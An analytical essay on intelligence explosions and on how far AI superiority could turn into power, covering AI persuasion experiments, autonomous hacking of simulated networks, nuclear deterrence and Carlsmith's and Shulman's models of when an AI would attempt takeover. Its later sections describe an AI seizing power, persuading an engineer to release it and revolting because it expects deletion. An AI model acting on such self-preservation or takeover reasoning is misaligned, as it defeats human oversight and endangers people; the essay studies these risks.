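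Infinite growth would require generation times to shrink towards zero quickly. If successive generations took one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many would fit into two months. A sequence of one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on would shrink too slowly, because the total time would grow without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

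A minimum generation time would not necessarily make the explosion slow, though. Suppose r is 2, as in the last row of the first table, but each improvement becomes available only at the end of a three-month round. After 15 months, the software would be about 15 times as efficient as at the start, by which point the original formula would have it rising almost without limit. After two years, it would be about 4,700 times as efficient. The delay would therefore set the leader back less than a year in reaching a thousandfold gain.

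Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would be exponential while people did the research, then speed up as AI took over. Once rounds of improvement could not get shorter, growth might settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the AI reached some limit. That limit could be far below the greatest possible intelligence, for instance because of the kind of chip or algorithm the AI used, or because its training data left out knowledge that people rarely write down.

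Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that he thought self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. But his paper warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

He also warns that nobody could tell from a short run of data how far an explosion would go. If an AI's capability rose by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but not necessarily heading for infinity. Small differences near the threshold could lead to very different futures, and current tests are too rough to detect them.

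### Waiting for computers and experiments

Labour would be plentiful once AI could do research as well as experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than current systems. Leading companies employ only thousands of people. Progress might then depend on whether all these AI researchers had enough resources to do their work.

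Self-improving AIs would need computing power to test their ideas. A company cannot easily get round this limit by making its software more efficient. If an advance halves the computing power needed for both experiments and training, the company can train a much more powerful model, but testing the next idea at that scale may take as much computing power as before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the version where the size of experiments matters by itself, labour replaces computing power easily and an intelligence explosion remains possible. In the version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour does not replace it easily, and the shortage of computing power would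 prevent an explosion.

Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. They can already predict some features of large models from much smaller ones, and a big AI workforce might find better ways to do this. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues conclude that only more data can settle the question.

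Some steps take time even with plenty of computers. The longest training runs last three months or more, so a company that had to train each new model from scratch could complete only about four generations a year. It might instead keep improving the same model after its initial training, or find ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much either could help.

The AI might also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. Companies increasingly train models on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Much of AI research can be checked this way, because an AI can change some code and soon see whether a model has improved. Biology is usually slower, since a new drug has to be tested in living things. An explosion could therefore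 produce an AI that was superb at AI research but much worse at inventing weapons or medicines.

Tasks that only people can do could also limit the speed of research, but how much depends on whether more work on other tasks can make up for them. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks and nothing could make up for them, research could go at most ten times faster. If other work could make up for them as well as Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 370 times faster, given unlimited computing power and all the human researchers working on the tasks that only they can do. Neither limit would last if AI kept learning to do more of the remaining tasks.

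### How much of the research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

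These figures come from a company that sells AI and used its own models to rate how much of the work they led. The figures also measure AI's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

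In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Chan and colleagues point out that today's AI systems cannot complete some tasks without human help. GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

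METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues find that if this length keeps doubling about every three months, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Ord cautions that the measure covers a fairly narrow range of computer tasks. An AI could become perfectly reliable at all of them and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

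None of these figures shows that the loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI can speed up its own progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs do not grow. Full automation would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow if r were below 1. But in Tadepalli's model, an explosion can begin before AI can do every task, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

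Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to reach the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the economists behind the work are more cautious in a METR (2026) research note. They call their calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain part is how much a more capable AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration might fade because data, computing power or experiments ran short, or because the gains applied only to AI research. But they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

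### What happens to a rival three months behind

Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The formula shows when the gap would widen. Suppose a rival starts three months after the leader, with as many computers as the leader and software as good as the leader's was at the start. The table gives the leader's software efficiency relative to the rival's, again assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

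| r | When the rival starts | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |

The rival stays three months behind in every row, but if r is above 1, those three months make a bigger and bigger difference. If improvements came only in three-month rounds, the gap at r = 2 would widen more slowly but would still reach a factor of about 17 after two years. The rival would catch up three months after the leader's progress levelled off, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the rival.

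A late start would matter less to a rival with more computers. If computing power sets the pace of research, a rival with twice as many computers would go through the same stages twice as fast and catch up six months after the leader began, whatever the value of r. It could then overtake the leader. This makes hardware especially important in a contest between the United States and China, where one side might have better software and the other might be able to build data centres faster.

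The rival could also start sooner. At r = 2, a rival with equal computers that began one week after the leader would be about 12 per cent behind after a year. It might start that early by making the same discoveries itself, or by stealing or copying the leader's model. A fast loop therefore widens a lead only if rivals cannot start their own soon afterwards. How soon they would need to start depends on how quickly the leader's software is doubling.

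## How far superior intelligence turns into power

A wide lead in AI does not by itself give anyone soldiers, factories or votes, but some writers expect a sufficiently superior mind to acquire them. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that human survival could come to depend on a machine's decisions, just as the survival of gorillas, which are much stronger than people, now depends on human decisions. Others reply that power depends on factories, armies, institutions and trust, and that thinking alone cannot replace any of these.

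Human history supports the first view less clearly than the comparison with gorillas does. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were at most a few million of them, all hunter-gatherers. They came to dominate the planet mainly in the last 10,000 years, with much the same brains as before, because they had accumulated knowledge, tools and ways of organizing large groups. Intelligence made this dominance possible, but took a very long time to produce it. An AI would start with most of what people have ever written down, so it might need far less time. It would also face opponents who, unlike gorillas, could see the danger and prepare for it.

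In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon thinks it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose where to attack by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence could not know the target before the order went out. It also could not predict whether two countries would be at war in three years, because too many small and invisible causes affect the outcome.

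Fearon also separates problems that a computer can nearly solve alone, such as finding a new drug, from those that require large numbers of people to change what they do. If an AI had a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones, with different departments wanting different things. These limits leave a lot of room for superior intelligence to bring power, since an army that guesses wrong about one attack can still win the war. But they suggest that intelligence will help much more on some routes to power than on others.

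### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into anything would not need its own army. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how close current models come to that level of persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

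In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging text messages with a partner for about 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI shifted it.

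| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI faced 56 strong debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Even so, the researchers estimated that the best individual persuader scored 4 points below the AI's average.

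In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Speed and volume are a real advantage, but the results give no sign that the AI understood people more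 deeply than a good debater does.

Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

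Someone trying to seize power would need people to do much more than move a slider. Officers would have to disobey orders, or an engineer would have to connect a confined system to the internet, and they would be taking a great personal risk. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes matters, so we cannot infer from the experiments how often an AI would persuade people to take such risks. But an AI can hold millions of conversations at once, and it may need only one engineer to give in. It could also talk to the same people every day for years, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

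Persuading a whole society is harder, because rivals would use AI too. Fearon accepts that an AI able to persuade huge majorities of any opinion would have godlike power, but he finds the idea fanciful. He thinks it more likely that rival campaigns would leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. That could weaken a country without giving anyone control of it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if every campaign relied on the same few AI models, the companies that built them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models would argue for.

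### Breaking into computers

Progress in hacking has been much faster. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, where an AI has to combine many steps into a complete attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such network, The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it until April 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview a month later, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder network.

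| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

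The first two networks were small and had no active defences. Zero Energy had much stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI and its partners spent five months preparing it, and a model solved it the first time they used it. While working on it, the models did original research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and a median cost of $168.

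Real targets are harder in several ways. Help Net Security lists AISI's reservations about the test. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AIs were watching for attacks and responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Some software lacked recent security updates, one important protection did not work in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users.

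In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he also says that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AI agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face.

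Hacking can bring an AI money, secrets and computers to run on, which it could use to pursue power by other means. It is less certain how long the AI could rely on them. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as a nuclear arsenal, from covert ones that opponents could neutralize if they knew about them. A secret flaw in an enemy's software is covert, so an attacker cannot easily use it as a threat without giving the enemy a chance to fix it.

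Armies depend on computers too. Fearon suggests that if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, neither would be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more reluctant to attack. A one-sided advantage would be far more dangerous, because a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications might win a conventional war quickly. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, and he expects most damage to communications to be temporary.

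### Laboratory work

Biology is a good place to look for the limits of pure thought, because a plan has to work in living cells. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks like those in virus research.

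Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it finished the core sequence of tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small handicap to a substantial benefit.

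The result suggests that in mid-2025 good advice could not replace practical experience. This may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026. The trial also tested beginners, whereas an AI seeking power might hire experienced scientists or use automated laboratories. And such a trial cannot show whether a superintelligence would think of something no scientist has, as Yudkowsky's scenario of made-to-order proteins requires.

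Even a great advance in biological weapons might not let anyone rule the world. Fearon worries less about states than about individuals and small groups, because states have to fear retaliation. If AI gave thousands of people the means to cause an epidemic, some of them would probably try. In Sotala's terms, each might have a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Fearon adds that making such weapons in quantity and delivering them is a separate problem from knowing how they work, and has probably held terrorists back.

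### Nuclear weapons and the attack nobody can rehearse

A state that wanted to rule the world would eventually have to overcome countries with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could do this by finding and disabling a rival's weapons and shooting down any that were left. Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such an attempt, even if the targeted states had no advanced AI.

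Fearon points out that until 1945, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which the side that cares more may accept a greater risk. On this view, even if AI made a country enormously rich and its army superb, that country still could not safely invade North Korea.

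Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reach a similar conclusion in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could remove a state's ability to strike back. It could destroy all the state's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders would use to order a launch, or build defences that stop its missiles.

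An attacker would have to find all the nuclear weapons before it could destroy them. Submarines are the hardest to find, because radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and the submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Launchers on lorries are easier to find, and Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, but defenders can respond cheaply with netting, decoys and faster lorries. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would have achieved very little.

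A simple formula illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that an attacker has to destroy n targets and destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

P(no target survives) = pⁿ

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

In practice the failures would not be independent. If one kind of decoy fooled the AI in one place, it might fool it everywhere, and many weapons would survive.

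The attacker also could not find out p in advance. It could test a missile or a sensor separately, but not the whole attack, which requires thousands of steps to work together on the same day against an enemy that is trying to hide. A trial run against the real target would reveal the plan, and the enemy would then move its launchers or repair its computers. Engineers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, and a first strike allows no trials. An AI could run millions of simulations, but they would all depend on assumptions about what the enemy had hidden, and a superintelligence might have no more information about that than anyone else. A president would have to rely on the AI's estimate, and the country could lose its cities if the estimate was wrong.

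The other two methods have similar problems. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use codes that exist only on paper. It can get round missile defences with weapons that change course unpredictably or do not fly. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which Russia seems to have developed partly because it feared American missile defences. A perfect missile shield would encourage other states to find more alternatives to missiles.

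Fearon's case is strongest when defenders have time to respond. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states are temporarily vulnerable. Rivals would notice a state covering the ocean with sensors, which would take years, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how well it analysed data it already had, and so would not know that they needed better decoys. Winter-Levy still expects the physics of the ocean and the caution of military institutions to slow an attacker.

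Mistaken beliefs could be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that states that feared a first strike might be quick to fire in a crisis, whether or not the fear was justified. A country might therefore provoke a nuclear war by appearing close to winning, even if it could not win.

Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and says he is not sure what could be done about it. The persuasion experiments found nothing close to this ability. A less extreme and more plausible possibility is that a government comes to rely on an AI's advice and gradually lets it make the decisions. Nuclear weapons that protect a country from invasion would not stop it from losing control of its government in either of these ways.

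He also says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. This gap matters because a threat of retaliation works only on someone who has something to lose. As pimpale notes, a terrorist or a dictator may not care how many of his people die. An indifferent AI would care even less about cities, though it would have reason to avoid a nuclear war while it depended on human industry. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, so a state with a large lead in AI might dominate many of them without challenging a nuclear power.

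### The time it takes to build things

If an AI could not win with existing weapons, it would need new ones. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that getting them would probably take a long time. They study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually affect almost every part of an economy, and conclude that these technologies change warfare broadly but late, mostly by making the whole economy more productive. The benefits go mainly to countries with a strong industrial base in the technology, which may not include the one that invented it.

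The main example here is electricity, which took decades to spread through factories. Thomas Edison opened his first large power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1919. Owners had arranged their factories around a central steam engine and gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt them.

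AI might spread faster than technologies that required companies to rebuild their factories, because companies can install it as software and it could plan the changes itself. Military use would still require tests, new training and new rules. Winter-Levy doubts that armed forces would hurry these when a mistake could provoke a nuclear attack. Pimpale adds that inventing a powerful new weapon might require physical experiments, large amounts of energy and costly materials. He also expects the first weapons a superintelligence built to be ones that people can already foresee, since those would be the easiest to make. H. G. Wells, for instance, foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone made one.

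Once a design exists, the speed of production depends on how quickly factories can multiply. If output doubles every D months, the time needed to raise it from N₀ to N is:

Time = D × log₂(N/N₀)

The United States raised its production of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, roughly doubling it every year. It had a huge car industry to convert and spent a large part of its national income on the war. Ukraine expanded drone production much faster after the Russian invasion of 2022. By most accounts, within two years its output rose from several thousand drones a year to about two million, doubling about every three months. But these were mostly small, cheap aircraft assembled from parts already in mass production, many imported from China.

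Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these are arms fixed to the floor, which could not replace a soldier or an electrician. Raising robot output a thousandfold would take ten doublings. That would take ten years at the pace of American aircraft production, or two and a half years at the pace of Ukrainian drone production. Both are much longer than the seven months by which Chinese AI models have recently trailed American ones. A rival could see the factories from space and would have time to catch up.

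Robots that built more robots might beat both records, because the workforce would grow along with the factories. Even then, someone would have to open mines and build chip plants, and the slowest step would limit the rest. An AI could avoid most of this delay by gaining control of existing factories and armies.

### What Cortés and Pizarro had

A report quoted in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Kokotajlo argued in more detail in a 2020 essay that the Spanish conquests, carried out by a few hundred Spaniards, are evidence that a small group with moderate advantages can take over a much larger society.

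Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec empire had several million subjects. Within months he entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner. The city fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby but came to the meeting with attendants who were mostly unarmed. The Spaniards seized him and killed thousands of his followers without losing a man. Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for months, and his generals mostly refrained from attacking while his people collected a ransom of gold and silver.

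Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spaniards a great advantage in battle. The Spaniards also had more relevant knowledge. Pizarro could learn from Cortés how useful it was to capture a ruler, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of the Aztecs. None of this means the Spaniards were more intelligent. The conquests are evidence of what an advantage in weapons and knowledge can achieve, and an AI's advantage might lie partly in the same things.

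Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and repeatedly attacked, first fought Cortés and then joined him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed more than half of them. Cortés returned the next year with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies. In Peru, the Incas had just fought a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar. Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards, and several peoples whom the Incas had conquered fought on the Spanish side.

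Disease mattered too, but differently in Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled Cortés, and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population before the siege began. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father and so led to the civil war, though historians dispute which disease it was. Disease did not directly help Pizarro at Cajamarca. Over the following century, epidemics killed most of the native population of both regions, which made it much easier for Spain to keep the territory it had taken.

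Kokotajlo answers that disease was not essential, citing the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of an epidemic. He took Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men. But the Portuguese mostly held ports and sea routes and did not rule large inland empires. The comparison suggests that a small force with better weapons can seize valuable places on its own but needs allies, disease or both to control a whole society.

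The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded, so anyone who judged only from Cortés and Pizarro would greatly overestimate the odds of success. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of 110 men. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Even in Peru, the victory was not final. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for months. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

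The conquests still suggest that a newcomer can take power without first building its own army. Cortés used an army that others had raised, and Pizarro gave orders through the existing Inca government. An AI could exploit the many rivalries between today's countries and companies by offering each side help against the other. People today know far more about each other than the Aztecs and Incas did, and they can read about Cortés. But the leaders of Tlaxcala had good reasons to ally with him, and they could not foresee that Spain would end up ruling them as well.

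The Tlaxcalans had a chance to stop Cortés in 1520, when his defeated army reached Tlaxcala wounded and exhausted. Some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to turn on the Spaniards, but most decided to keep the alliance. An AI without factories or soldiers of its own would depend on its human allies in the same way, until it no longer needed them.

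## Whether the holder would use the advantage, and whether good intentions make it safe

Someone who could take over the world might choose not to. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to impose a world government. Experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute. The comparison is reassuring only if the United States could have conquered the world, and if whoever controlled a superintelligence would have similar reasons to hold back.

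### The American nuclear monopoly

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. One was to build up its arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if threats failed, destroy its ability to make a bomb. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the American bomb, favoured a preventive war. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the design, and he thought war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had its own arsenal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also supported preventive war at times, though he later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

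The other way was by agreement. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have put nuclear weapons under the control of an international agency. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the new system was working. Although the plan looked generous in Washington, Soviet leaders thought it would make American dominance permanent. They rejected it because the United States and its allies could easily outvote the Soviets.

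The bomb probably would not have been enough for conquest. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that. Aircraft had to carry them past Soviet defences, because nobody yet had long-range missiles. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post also guesses that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another thinks the United States would have found it very hard to keep its dominance even if it had won.

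The monopoly was therefore probably a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. American restraint shows that a country can pass up a large, uncertain gain, but it is weak evidence about what a country would do if it were sure of winning.

### Why people hesitate and an AI might not

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who held a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. One is that they may be averse to risk. Dialogue Review explains that most people would not bet everything they own for an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain a tenth more.

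Diminishing returns can explain much of this caution. Suppose a state has half of the world's resources, would have all of them if it won a war of conquest, and would keep 5 per cent if it lost. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it would attack whenever its chance of winning was above 47 per cent. If it valued each doubling of its resources equally, it would need a chance of at least 77 per cent. An AI that always wanted more paperclips would value resources in proportion to their quantity. A reader of KatjaGrace's post suggests that such an AI might accept a gamble that the United States would have refused, especially if it considered all the resources it could one day reach in space.

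Internal dissent is another obstacle for people. A movement supported by 60 per cent of a country might be able to take power from the other 40 per cent, but a faction inside the movement may dislike the campaign or its results and turn against the rest. People may also balk at the attack itself. Bombing 20 Soviet cities would have been a moral catastrophe, and the American public might not have supported it. According to Bostrom, an AI might face few of these barriers, since it could be a single agent with no allies to keep happy and no scruples about killing.

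People and AI may differ less sharply than this suggests. An AI might consist of many copies, and Carlsmith points out that each copy could want power for itself. At least one of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part. An AI with the modest demands that Shulman recommends would also have little use for extra resources.

People, meanwhile, might lose some of their reasons for restraint. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Its leaders would face much less risk than Truman did, and its citizens might see little to object to. So Bostrom's reasons for restraint apply to human conquerors mainly while conquest is bloody and uncertain, and a large enough lead in technology could remove both the bloodshed and the uncertainty.

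### When an AI would try to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described three sets of conditions that an AI would normally have to meet before trying to seize power.

1. Agency: the AI makes plans and carries them through, and it understands the world well enough to consider seizing power as one of its options.
2. Motivation: it cares about some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that only has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to steal more computers and use them.
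3. Incentive: all things considered, trying to seize power looks better to it than the best alternative.

Carlsmith expects advanced AI agents to meet the first two conditions by default, or come close, because companies want agents that can do things like help a business grow over five years. He thinks the third is much less certain and that writers on AI risk have neglected it. Instrumental convergence gives an AI some reason to want power, but the AI may have stronger reasons not to take it.

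He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. She has to weigh how much she likes her present life against how much she wants money she could spend only as a fugitive. She may also hate the idea of lying and stealing, or be terrified of prison. Most people in her position would have good reason not to try, even though $10 million would be useful for almost any goal.

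Shulman's condition for a revolt becomes very simple if a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, a failed one 0 and the status quo b. With a chance of success p, the agent tries only if:

p > b

A contented agent with b = 0.95 waits unless it is at least 95 per cent sure of success, while a thwarted one with b = 0.05 will try at any chance above 5 per cent. A dictator who expects his enemies to overthrow and shoot him has a very low b, and so does an AI that expects its developers to delete it.

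Scruples and the fear of failure can be added to the formula. If the agent dislikes what it would have to do to succeed by an amount i, and a failed attempt is worth −f instead of 0, then it tries only if:

p > (b + f) / (1 − i + f)

| Agent | b | i | f | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Thwarted | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Thwarted, but dreads failure | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 53% |
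| Thwarted, but has strong scruples | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| Fairly contented, with some scruples | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | It never tries |

The numbers are invented, but the last row illustrates why Carlsmith thinks imperfect safeguards could work together. Society prevents theft partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it difficult, and neither has to work perfectly. Developers could likewise shape an AI's motives and limit what it can do.

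An agent with a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to fear failure, so even the contented agent in the first row will act. Scruples about particular methods also matter less, because an AI with many ways to take over can look for one that its scruples allow. An AI that will not lie, for example, might be able to take over using carefully chosen truths. Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument that an AI would take over is much simpler to make in this extreme case than in others. An objection to ruling people at all might still restrain the AI, since every method of taking over would violate it.

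Carlsmith is not convinced that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage. Like Christiano, he expects slightly weaker AIs to come first, and developers could use them to strengthen computer security and monitor the new system. But those AIs might join a revolt, or stop obeying people for reasons of their own. He therefore expects a time when people will stay in control only if AIs choose not to seize power or active efforts to restrict them succeed. The motives of many AIs would then matter, even if none of them could take over the world alone.

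### Why a gentle takeover is harder

An agent's values also affect how capable it must be to get what it wants. Sotala compares an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi with one that wants to make the people now alive happy. The first might destroy civilization to remove a possible threat to its calculations. The second would have to take power without killing many people, which might require subtler methods and more ability.

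This protection depends on exactly what the AI values. If its goal were human happiness in general, rather than the happiness of people who already exist, it might kill everyone and create far more happy simulated people, sincerely believing this to be an improvement.

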